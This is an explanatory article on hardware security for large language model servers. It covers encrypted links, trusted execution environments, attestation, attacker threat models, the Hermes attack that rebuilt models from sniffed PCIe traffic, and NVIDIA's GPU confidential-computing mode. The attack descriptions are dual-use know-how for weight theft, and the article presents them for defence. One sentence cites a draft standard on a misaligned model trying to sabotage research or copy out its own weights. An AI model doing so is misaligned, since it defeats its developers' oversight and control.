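# Hardware security of large language model deployments: the threat model, encrypted links and attestation

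## Where do a language model's weights and prompts travel inside a data centre?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets through training. Developers run these models on servers in data centres, often owned by another company, and the people who send prompts usually own neither the model nor the servers. Hardware security concerns the processors, memory chips, cables and firmware (the low-level software inside devices) that weights and prompts pass through, and the people who control or can touch them. Someone could obtain the model by copying its weights, or read users' conversations from the memory of the server that handles them.

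Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that on an ordinary server, prompts, answers and weights are all unencrypted in the server's memory and on its internal links while a model runs. The operator (the company that runs the servers, and its staff) can read them there.

### The parts of an AI server

The server in that study is fairly typical. It is an Intel Xeon machine with two processor sockets and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the serving software, and keeps its working data in memory modules plugged into the board beside it. The processor, its firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (software that divides one machine into several virtual ones) make up the host. The GPUs, chips that carry out the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, do nearly all of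 the model's computation. Each GPU has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked inside its own package.

PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, joins the GPUs and the network card to the host. NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link, joins GPUs to one another. Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices on PCIe read and write the host's memory without the processor copying each byte. This saves the processor a lot of work, but it gives whoever controls a device a possible way into that memory.

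These links differ enormously in speed, which determines where data can stay. According to NVIDIA's specification for Rubin, its GPU generation now in full production, each GPU has 288 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) to that memory, 3 TB/s over NVLink and 0.45 TB/s over the network. NVIDIA's technical account of the platform lists PCIe at 0.256 TB/s, counting both directions. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and the GPU has to read all the weights to produce one token (a word or a piece of one). Reading them from HBM takes about 7 milliseconds, while fetching them over PCIe, at 128 GB per second in one direction, would take more than a second. Operators therefore load the weights into HBM once and leave them there.

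### The path of a prompt

When a user submits a question, the browser encrypts it with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and sends it to the data centre. There, a network card receives the packets and writes them, still encrypted, to host memory by DMA. A processor then decrypts them, either on the server that runs the model or earlier, on a machine that spreads requests over many servers. From then on, the question is in memory as plain text. The serving software adds the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then converts all of this text into token numbers.

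The token numbers cross PCIe into the GPU's memory, at a few kilobytes per thousand tokens. The processor also uses PCIe to send the commands that launch each piece of computation on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic 36-layer model to study this traffic, and each step of its output took about 181 launches, unless the software had recorded the whole sequence beforehand as one unit.

Inside the GPU, each layer of the model computes one or more pairs of number lists for each token, called keys and values, which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. The GPU stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache is far larger than the text. A model with 80 layers and eight pairs of 128-number lists per layer, at two bytes a number, stores about 330 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 33 GB. The cache is also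 nearly as sensitive as the text, because the same model computes essentially the same entries from the same words. Someone who has both the cache and the weights can therefore test guesses at the prompt one token at a time.

Many models run across several GPUs. In one common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes only part of each result, so the GPUs exchange these partial results (activations) over NVLink and add them up. This operation, called an all-reduce, typically happens twice per layer. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token and sends its number across PCIe to the host, where the processor converts it to text, encrypts it under TLS and sends it to the network card. The process then repeats for the next token.

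Some deployments use a different route. In NVIDIA's Rubin racks, which join 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, a chip-to-chip version of NVLink carries the traffic between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA has also added a storage tier to that platform, which keeps KV caches after a request ends so that several servers can reuse them. Data derived from a user's conversation may therefore be stored outside the GPUs and cross the network between servers.

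### The path of the weights, and what training adds

The weights start as files on a disk or a storage server, preferably encrypted. The host reads them into its own memory, decrypts them if needed, and copies them in bulk over PCIe into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). During loading there can be three copies, in storage, host memory and the GPU, and a thief needs only one of them. The copy in HBM stays there for as long as the service runs.

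Training moves much more data. Batches of training text follow the prompt's path into the GPUs, but each GPU, or group of GPUs, works on a different batch and computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. The GPUs have to combine their gradients before they can update the weights, which takes an all-reduce over as much data as the model itself. If the model is too big for every GPU to hold a full copy, each keeps a fragment and collects the missing ones from the other GPUs when it needs them (an all-gather). A large training run spans many servers, so gradients and weight fragments leave each server through its network cards at every step. The developer also saves the weights to storage at intervals, in case the run fails.

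NVIDIA's newest NVLink switches do part of this addition. The numbers must be unencrypted for a switch to add them, so the switch chip also needs protecting.

### What has to be readable, and where

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk, data in transit is moving over a link, and data in use is being processed. Encryption has long protected data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to encrypt because ordinary arithmetic needs the actual numbers. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put their computational overhead at a factor of 100 to 10,000, which is too high for interactive use of large models.

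So each asset has some points where it must be readable, and others where it is readable only because nobody has encrypted it.

| Asset | Where it passes | Where the computation needs it readable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage, host memory, PCIe, HBM; in training also NVLink and the network | The GPU; the host too, if it decrypts the files |
| Prompts and outputs | Network, host memory, PCIe, HBM | The processor that converts between text and tokens; the GPU |
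| KV cache | HBM; sometimes host memory, storage and the network | The GPU |
| Training data | Storage, host memory, PCIe, HBM | The processor that prepares it; the GPU |
| Gradients | HBM, NVLink, network | The GPU; any switch that adds them |
| Encryption keys | Ideally nowhere outside protected hardware | Whichever processor or circuit encrypts and decrypts |

No row in the table requires data to be readable on a cable, in a memory module or on a disk. In principle, a circuit on the GPU could also decrypt data as it arrives from HBM, but sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, does this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell encrypts HBM. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both Blackwell and its predecessor, Hopper, hold the weights in HBM as plaintext and restrict which code may read them, because the GPU reads the weights on every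 pass and encryption would slow each read. The second account looks more likely, because NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), presents NVLink encryption as what Blackwell's multi-GPU mode adds. If HBM is unencrypted, its defence against a physical attacker is the difficulty of probing memory inside a sealed package.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

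Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the data. It fails if a technician clips a recorder onto the PCIe link and reads what a patient asked a medical chatbot.

Integrity means that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for models, flipping one particular bit changes a weight of 0.5 to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. An attacker can flip that bit without learning the weight's value.

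Freshness means that data read back are the latest version. For example, a memory location might record whether a customer has access to a model. An attacker could save its encrypted contents while the customer has access, wait until the operator revokes that access, and write the saved copy back. The data are genuine and decrypt properly, but they are out of date. This is called a replay attack.

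### Two ways to use one cipher

AES, the standard cipher in this field, uses a secret key to encrypt a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block and to decrypt it again. A single block is rarely enough, so engineers use AES in a "mode" that handles longer data. The choice of mode determines which of the three properties the data get.

AES-GCM is the usual mode for links. The sender gives each message a fresh number $N$, 96 bits long, and encrypts block $i$ of the text, $P_i$, as

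$$C_i = P_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(N, i),$$

where $K$ is the key and $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. AES here produces a stream of random-looking bits that masks the text. Because $N$ changes, the same prompt sent twice looks entirely different on the wire. If a sender ever uses one $N$ for two messages under the same key, the masks cancel, and an eavesdropper who combines the two ciphertexts gets the difference between the two texts.

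The mask does not protect integrity. Flipping a bit of $C_i$ flips the same bit of $P_i$, so an attacker could still alter the 0.5 weight. GCM therefore adds a tag, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext, $N$ and the key. The receiver computes it again and rejects the message if the two differ. The two ends also use $N$ to ensure freshness. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain for NVIDIA's GPUs, the receiver ignores any number that arrives with a message and uses its own running count, so it checks a replayed message against the wrong $N$ and the tag fails. Even a 96-bit count eventually runs out, and the two ends must then change keys. In the release notes for Hopper, NVIDIA (2024) promised confidentiality only up to the limits of NIST SP 800-38D, the American standard for AES-GCM.

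Server memory mostly uses AES-XTS. A processor reads and writes memory in small pieces, in any order, and a fresh number and a tag for every piece would take up space and extra memory accesses. XTS does without both. It computes a value $T$ from the address of each 16-byte block and encrypts as

$$C = \mathrm{AES}_K(P \oplus T) \oplus T.$$

The same data encrypt to different ciphertexts at different addresses, but always to the same ciphertext at a given address. An observer who sees a location alternate between two ciphertexts therefore knows that the value is switching back and forth, and may guess what it means. Altered ciphertext decrypts to nonsense without triggering an error, and an old ciphertext put back at its original address decrypts correctly to the old data.

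Chip designers knowingly accepted these weaknesses. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) traces the decision to Intel's first version of SGX, a system for protecting single programs. SGX gave memory all three properties with a tree of check values whose root never left the processor. The tree increased memory use by about a quarter, every access required checking a path through it, and Intel capped the protected area at 256 MB, a tiny fraction of what a language model needs. Later designs dropped the tree. AMD's server chips use XEX, the scheme XTS builds on, with no check on ordinary data. Intel's current system adds a 28-bit check code but stores it in the same memory modules as the data, so an attacker who restores old data can also restore the matching code.

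Descriptions of these products often overstate the protection they provide. Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware detects replay in protected memory, but their study measures performance and assumes the security guarantees hold. Intel's account of its own hardware deserves more weight on this point. Responding to researchers who had attacked SGX with devices on the memory bus, Intel stated that AES-XTS memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access.

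### Hashes, signatures and protected machines

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of a 140 GB weight file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to an owner, who signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. With a GCM tag, both ends of a link hold the same key, so either could have made the tag, and it cannot prove to a third party which one did. The tag is therefore not a signature in this sense, although Nertney and Mandakolathur call it a digital signature.

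Chipmakers combine these tools in the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip or system that other software on the machine, including the operating system, is not supposed to read or alter. The processor restricts which code may access the area and encrypts its data before sending it to the memory modules. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system and programs, is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A cloud company still starts the CVM, gives it memory and schedules its work, but should not be able to see inside. Wilke reports that TDX stops the host's software from reading or writing the CVM's contents even in encrypted form, while SEV-SNP stops it only from writing them.

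A CVM also blocks devices from accessing its private memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy for disks and network cards, in which software in the CVM encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory, where the device can fetch it by DMA. Unlike a disk, which can store the data encrypted, a GPU must decrypt it to compute on it, so the GPU needs its own keys and a place inside the protected boundary, which NVIDIA has offered since Hopper.

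These protections help customers only if they can tell a real CVM from an imitation. The hardware can therefore produce a signed report identifying itself and the firmware and software it has loaded. This is called attestation. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key into the CVM only after the report has been verified, which is the sequence NVIDIA describes for its Blackwell GPUs.

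## Who could attack the hardware, and what could they take or change?

Engineers answer that question with a threat model, which states what needs protecting (the assets), who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which parts of the system the defender assumes to be sound. Whether a server counts as secure depends on the threat model. When a chipmaker and a research team disagree about an attack on encrypted memory, they often agree on the technical facts and dispute only whether the threat model should include such an attacker.

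Most of the assets are those described earlier: weights, prompts, outputs, the KV cache, training data, gradients and keys. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026), which concerns chips built to run language models, adds two smaller ones, the metadata needed to interpret compressed weights and the microcode that schedules work on the chip. It also covers tampering, by which an attacker could corrupt outputs at random, steer particular outputs, stop the service, or slowly degrade the model without anyone noticing.

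Weights get the most attention, largely for economic reasons. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost and also escapes any monitoring or restrictions that the developer imposed. The architecture (the arrangement of layers) is valuable too, but an engineer can memorise it, so hardware security does much less to protect it.

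### Confidential data and a confidential model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the three parties usually involved in running a model on an AI server. (Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, is a security company; Anthropic develops the Claude models.) The model owner trained the model, the data owner sends it prompts, and the service provider runs the machines. None of them wants to have to trust the other two. NVIDIA calls this a "circular lack of trust", because the provider also worries that a customer's software might contain malicious code that attacks the host.

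Hardware security therefore has two separate goals, confidential data and a confidential model. Data is confidential if only the user and the model can read or alter the prompts and answers. A model is confidential if its weights and architecture stay hidden from the provider and the users. Some services need only one of these. A hospital that rents servers to run a freely downloadable model needs to protect patients' records, but the weights are already public. A bank that installs a developer's proprietary model on its own machines already keeps its prompts in-house, but the developer needs to protect the model from the bank, which is the most likely thief.

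Prompts and weights also need different engineering. Prompts come in all day from many users, and for confidential data the user's device has to encrypt each one with a key that only the TEE can use. If the provider decrypts web traffic on a separate machine in front of the TEE, it can read the prompts before any GPU protection begins. Weights arrive rarely, in one large encrypted file, and the hard part is deciding who holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using a key service run by the cloud company hosting the model undermines confidentiality, because the company could use the service to decrypt the weights.

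One program inside the TEE has to decrypt both the weights and the prompts. If the model owner builds that program alone, the users cannot tell whether it copies their prompts somewhere. If the provider builds it alone, the model owner cannot tell whether it copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code and check that the running program was built from it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict and says the parties can usually agree on signed and measured software without unrestricted access to each other's code, though sensitive deployments may still need a review.

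NVIDIA also says that its protection does not prevent an application from logging data. A chatbot company could store every conversation in its own log even if the hardware is secure. Strict confidentiality therefore requires users to verify the software as well as the chip.

### Attackers in order of access

The attacker with the least access is another customer of the same cloud. The hypervisor keeps customers apart, but they may share processor caches, a network or even a GPU, and one customer can learn something about another by timing these. Gu and colleagues cite research that found weaknesses in GPU caches and in the NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU among several users. Those attacks generally need direct access to the victim's GPU, so they matter less when each customer gets a whole GPU. *CloakLM* also considers a customer whose own GPU is on the same NVLink network as the victim's.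 A customer might also try to flip bits in someone else's memory by rapidly accessing adjacent memory, an attack called Rowhammer.

Someone who controls the host can do far more. This may be an administrator or a remote hacker who has stolen an administrator's password. Confidential computing exists mainly to stop this attacker, who on an ordinary server can copy the weights out of host memory as they load. Gu and colleagues write that the threat model for NVIDIA's GPU-CC assumes this attacker controls the boot firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor and every attached device. The attacker can also install different GPU firmware, move a GPU from one CVM to another, or work through the baseboard management controller, a separate computer for managing the server remotely.

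Operator staff with brief physical access are in some ways weaker attackers. A technician replacing a disk may have ten minutes at an open rack and no password. That is enough to pull out memory modules and read them elsewhere before their contents fade (a cold-boot attack), or to fit an interposer, a small circuit between a component and its socket that records the signals passing through. The technician may also be able to take control of the host. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

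Attackers who have the hardware in a laboratory have no time limit. They can open a chip's package and place probes on the wiring, measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its supply voltage to cause an error at a chosen moment. A server that has been switched off no longer holds a model in its HBM, so they would probably be looking for keys. The private key that signs attestation reports would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine protected one. Intel acknowledges that researchers with memory-bus devices could attack the attestation keys of SGX, its older system for protecting single programs.

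The last attacker alters parts before delivery and may never need to visit the data centre. In their draft standard for AI developers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. An attacker can achieve something similar with less effort by changing a vendor's firmware source code or swapping components in transit. This attacker is usually a state, or a supplier acting for one.

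| Attacker | Links within reach | Assets exposed on an ordinary server | What remains if a CVM and GPU-CC work as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer | Shared network; sometimes a shared GPU or NVLink network | None directly; traces of activity in shared parts | The same traces |
| Someone who controls the host | PCIe, network, storage | Weights, prompts, outputs and keys in host memory; HBM through the GPU's driver | Encrypted data, with its size and timing; the power to stop the service |
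| Staff with brief physical access | PCIe, memory bus, network cables | Contents of memory modules and disks; traffic on any link they tap | Encrypted copies of the same; attacks on a live memory bus |
| A laboratory | All, including wiring inside packages | Everything, including HBM and keys inside chips | HBM and chip keys, at the risk of destroying the chip |
| A state or supplier | Those the altered part handles | Those the altered part handles | Much the same, if the altered part lies inside the protected boundary |

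Thiergart and colleagues also count the model as a possible insider, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. They judge that defences against such a model largely overlap with those against states, and have not yet written any specifically for it.

### RAND's levels

The table ranks attackers by how close they get to the hardware, whereas RAND ranks them by their resources. For the 2024 report, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five classes of attacker, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection needed to withstand the attacker class with the same number. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 as defence against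 crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as defence for a target that a nation state has made a priority. SL4 covers the more routine operations of leading state-backed groups.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the top class of attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They work for years with up to $1 billion and can use access that their state has built up over decades.

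Many of RAND's 38 attack routes involve hardware, including wiretaps, side channels (information leaked by timing, power use or emissions), direct physical access, defeating a chip's physical protection, and tampering with the supply chain. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company. By their scores, eight routes were probably infeasible for the lower three classes but feasible for one or both of the top two.

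These scores are pooled judgements, and they are weakest for hardware. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely about physical access, supply chains and especially side channels. RAND also cautions against judging safety by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid to develop a tool can reuse it for very little.

Attackers with more resources do not always have more access. A disgruntled technician belongs in RAND's third class and has a tiny fraction of a state's budget, but can already touch the machine. The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

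RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions are that the TEE must include protection against physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated and kept inside the TEE, and all code running there must have been audited and signed in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of such a model may want to deny its own staff access to the weights from the start of training. The condition about physical attack is hard to meet because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks.

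RAND's five classes have remained in use since 2024. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies them to the theft of research ideas and identifies 44 routes for it. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) on the fifth level. They want encryption on every link between AI chips, tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted during computation, and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The limit works because models are large. Sending out 140 GB at one megabit per second would take 13 days. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the data out on a disk.

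The most recent proposal, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), is for purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. RAND considers them feasible today with proven technology, while the task force behind the March draft is working towards 2028 or 2029. RAND's facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which suits national security or emergency response. The draft standard, however, has to accommodate a laboratory that trains new models and changes its code constantly, on chips whose security features take years to develop.

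### What the chipmakers cover and exclude

No chipmaker claims to stop all the attackers in the table. In slides on SEV-SNP, AMD says the system should prevent the hypervisor from reading, modifying or replaying a virtual machine's data, and from misreporting the processor's capabilities to the virtual machine. The replay protection works only against the hypervisor, because the memory encryption does not ensure that data read from memory is the latest version written.

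AMD also designed SEV-SNP to cover "offline" physical attacks, such as cold boot, but not "advanced" ones. A technician who pulls out a memory module gets ciphertext, but AMD doesn't promise protection if the technician instead leaves an interposer on the module while the server keeps running. When researchers demonstrated such a device on current DDR5 memory, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it also planned no mitigation for an attack by someone with both administrator rights and access to the motherboard.

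Intel similarly treats bus interposers as outside the scope of its AES-XTS memory encryption and does not plan to assign the earlier attacks on SGX a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends that position to the DDR5 attack, which applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel does point to an integrity mode on recent Xeons that adds protection against aliasing, in which an attacker makes two addresses lead to the same memory. Otherwise, it advises knowing whose building the machine is in. Platform owners can help by using certificates to show, during attestation, which machines they control.

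NVIDIA says that its system should keep weights, keys and working memory from anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, including host administrators and support staff. It excludes side channels, physical attacks, vulnerable code inside the CVM, a malicious system image from the model provider, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Gu and colleagues are more specific about physical attacks. In their account of the GPU-CC threat model, attackers can watch and manipulate traffic between the processor and the GPU, but opening the package to probe HBM is out of scope because they consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

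Taken literally, NVIDIA's exclusion of physical attack would leave out a recorder on the PCIe link, while Gu and colleagues would include it. The difference matters less than it seems, because a working AES-GCM channel protects the contents whether the eavesdropper is a piece of software or a person with a probe. The processor's memory is a weaker point. GPU-CC relies on a CVM to configure the GPU and hold its session keys, so anyone who breaks into the CVM has a way to the GPU's data as well. SecurityWeek reported that researchers used TEE.fail, the DDR5 attack, to break GPU attestation too.

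AMD promises to prevent certain speculative side channels, which exploit work that the processor does ahead of time. But AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a toolkit that let a malicious hypervisor observe confidential virtual machines, classifies every technique in the toolkit as out of scope. AMD's newer Zen 5 processors do have features that address some of this leakage.

None of the designs protects against denial of service, because encryption can't stop whoever runs the server from switching it off. The designs also assume an honest chipmaker, whose keys are used to authenticate the hardware and sign its firmware.

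Buyers do not always hear about these limits. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide for organisations, repeats a vendor's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel and AMD themselves contradict that description for the main server products.

### Hermes: a model rebuilt from the wire

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that protecting the host and the GPU is not enough, because the traffic between them is worth stealing, however chaotic it might have seemed. The victim is a company that sells its neural network installed on a machine, and the attacker is a customer who wants to avoid paying the annual licence fee. The paper assumes that the host has secure boot, disk encryption and even a TEE. However, the PCIe link is unencrypted, as it was on every GPU tested, and the customer can place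 a commercial PCIe analyser, a debugging tool, between the GPU and the host.

The attacker records the traffic while the model classifies a single image. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, running on the oldest GPU that Zhu and colleagues used, they recorded about 1.08 million packets, of which about 2% were useful. Packets arrived out of order, and NVIDIA had not published the format of the commands in them. The researchers therefore first ran networks whose structure they knew and noted the traffic that each kind of layer produced. Each kind of layer uses its own small programs on the GPU, and those programs also cross PCIe, so the attacker can identify a layer by recognising its program. The memory addresses in the commands show which layer feeds which. The attacker can read the weights directly, because the host sends them to the GPU unencrypted.

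They tried this on three consumer GPUs (the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and two for small photographs.

| Victim model | Parameters | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Minutes to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5–11 |
| VGG16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11–17 |
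| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6–10 |

Each accuracy figure comes from 10,000 test images and was the same on all three GPUs. Equal accuracy alone does not prove that the weights are equal, but they should match exactly because the method copies them instead of estimating them. The copies differed in structure only in ways that do not affect the output, such as lacking the dropout layers that a network uses only during training. Earlier attacks had recovered only parts of a model or produced a less accurate imitation.

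The models were tiny by today's standards. A model with 70 billion weights is more than 4,600 times the size of the largest one in the table. The analyser could store only 4 GB in each direction, and Zhu and colleagues found that even a 500 MB version of VGG16 slightly overflowed it because commands and other overhead added so much traffic. They regarded this as a limit of their equipment and noted that analysers with 64 GB were already on sale. Large models are also often split across GPUs. If a 140 GB model is split across eight, each PCIe link carries an eighth of the weights, or 17.5 GB. A recorder on one link would then capture only part of the model, but that part would be easier to store.

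The more important change is encryption. Zhu and colleagues named it as the first possible defence but thought it impractical for existing GPUs, which had no circuits for it. NVIDIA added those circuits with Hopper. If the GPU ran in confidential-computing mode, the same analyser would record ciphertext. But that mode is optional, and *CloakLM* reports that most inference still runs without it, so many servers still have the weakness that Hermes exploited.

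### Three seconds of weights

The timing of the traffic also affects what an eavesdropper can get. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits (two bytes) each, and a link that sustains 50 GB per second:

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 140\ \text{GB}, \qquad \frac{140\ \text{GB}}{50\ \text{GB/s}} = 2.8\ \text{s}.$$

The whole model crosses the link in about three seconds, if storage can supply it that fast, and then stays in HBM. Afterwards the link carries mainly token numbers and the commands that launch each computation. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer total 8 KB. At a million such exchanges a day, the conversation data would take two and a half weeks to add up to the size of the weights.

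Someone who taps the link after loading therefore gets users' conversations but no weights, however long they listen. User data is at risk whenever the system is running, while the weights are at risk mainly during loading. Operators reload the model after a crash or an update, and whenever demand requires another copy. An attacker who controls the host can also force a restart at any time, since nobody promises to prevent denial of service.

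Some deployments send more over the link. If the server moves the KV cache of a long conversation to host memory, tens of gigabytes can cross PCIe. If a model does not fit in HBM and the host keeps some of the weights, those weights cross again each time the GPU needs them. Usually, though, encryption on this link has to handle one very large transfer and then millions of very small messages.

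## How is traffic between the processor and the GPU encrypted?

The CVM and the GPU need shared keys that the host does not have, even though the host starts both and carries every message between them. The GPU must also block the host from accessing GPU memory once the data have arrived. GPU-CC, the mode that NVIDIA introduced with the H100, does both, but NVIDIA has published few specifications for it and keeps most of the software closed.

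The most detailed outside account is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out how the mode operates on an H100. They extended the analysis for the MLSys conference in 2026. The only part of the software they could read was the kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the CVM with the operating system's privileges. They added code to log what this driver exchanged with the GPU, intercepted calls to OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They made informed guesses about the parts they could not inspect, and labelled them as guesses.

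### Starting a GPU that the host cannot reprogram

Several small processors inside the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources and communicates only with the kernel-mode driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies signed commands and erases memory. It can decrypt data but not encrypt it. Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU, and their AES circuits can encrypt and decrypt it.

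A host administrator can write new firmware to the GPU, so the GPU must reject firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. On some boards a separate Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware, and permanent code inside the FSP checks it too. The driver then supplies the GSP's firmware in two parts. It puts both in ordinary shared memory, where the host could alter them, and sends the FSP the first part's location, hash and signature. The first part is a small program. The FSP copies it into the GPU, verifies its signature and runs it. The program then copies in the second part, the main firmware, and verifies it. The GPU copies each part before verifying it because the host could otherwise replace the file between the check and the copy.

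SEC2 starts last, in a step hidden inside the chip. The driver's code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, so NVIDIA may be moving some of the early security work to SEC2.

A signature proves that NVIDIA released the firmware, but the firmware may still have bugs, and an attacker could install an old signed version with a known flaw. The GPU therefore reports which firmware versions it is running, and the CVM can check them through attestation before it sends any data.

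The host also decides whether the GPU runs in confidential mode. As NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the H100's confidential mode, a change of mode takes effect only after a reset. The GPU's firmware then wipes the memory, sets up a firewall against outside access, and then turns on PCIe. This order should prevent the host from reading data left by the previous customer. If the host never turns the mode on, attestation will show that. According to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for a later driver, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" flag, and the user can set it without checking anything.

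### One handshake and 44 keys

The driver in the CVM and the GSP set up their keys with SPDM, an industry protocol by which two pieces of hardware authenticate and agree on session keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the core of it as a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime $p$ and a number $g$. The driver picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, while the GPU picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

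$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p.$$

Both sides now have $g^{ab} \bmod p$, which never crossed the link. The host sees the two numbers that were sent, and the security of the exchange depends on how hard it is to compute the shared value from them.

A dishonest host could try to run one exchange with the driver while posing as the GPU, and another with the GPU while posing as the driver. To prevent this, the GPU proves its identity with a certificate that depends on a secret built into the chip during manufacture.

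The processor and the GPU derive a set of keys from their shared secret, rather than encrypting everything with the secret itself. Gu and colleagues listed these keys by engine.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Two kinds of reports about memory faults | 2 |
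| SEC2 | Commands and data from the CVM: one key for signing and one for encryption at each of two privilege levels | 4 |
| SEC2 | Orders to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |
| Total | | 44 |

Each direction of traffic has its own key, so the driver and the GPU can't both use the same message number with the same key. If they shared a key and started counting from the same number, their first messages would have the same number.

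The two privilege levels belong to different software inside the CVM. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, includes a library that runs as part of the user's application and gets only the "user" keys. The kernel-mode software has its own keys for operations such as changing the GPU's page tables, which determine where each program's data is stored. A bug that leaked the application's keys would therefore not let an attacker forge those operations.

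Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the hypervisor cannot access the keys, which last only for the session. The system destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

### Closing the GPU's memory to the host

Inside the GPU, access rules protect data. GPU-CC sets aside most of the memory, for instance 90%, as a compute protected region, which the host cannot read or write over PCIe. Once an engine that does the model's arithmetic has used protected memory, it cannot access anything outside the region, and any attempt causes a fault. Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt what they take out, and decrypt and check what they bring in.

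A host normally controls a GPU through two ranges of PCIe addresses. One gives access to the GPU's memory, and the other to its registers, small storage cells that hold settings and status information. GPU-CC blocks access to the protected region of memory through the first range and places a filter called the "BAR0 decoupler" on the second.

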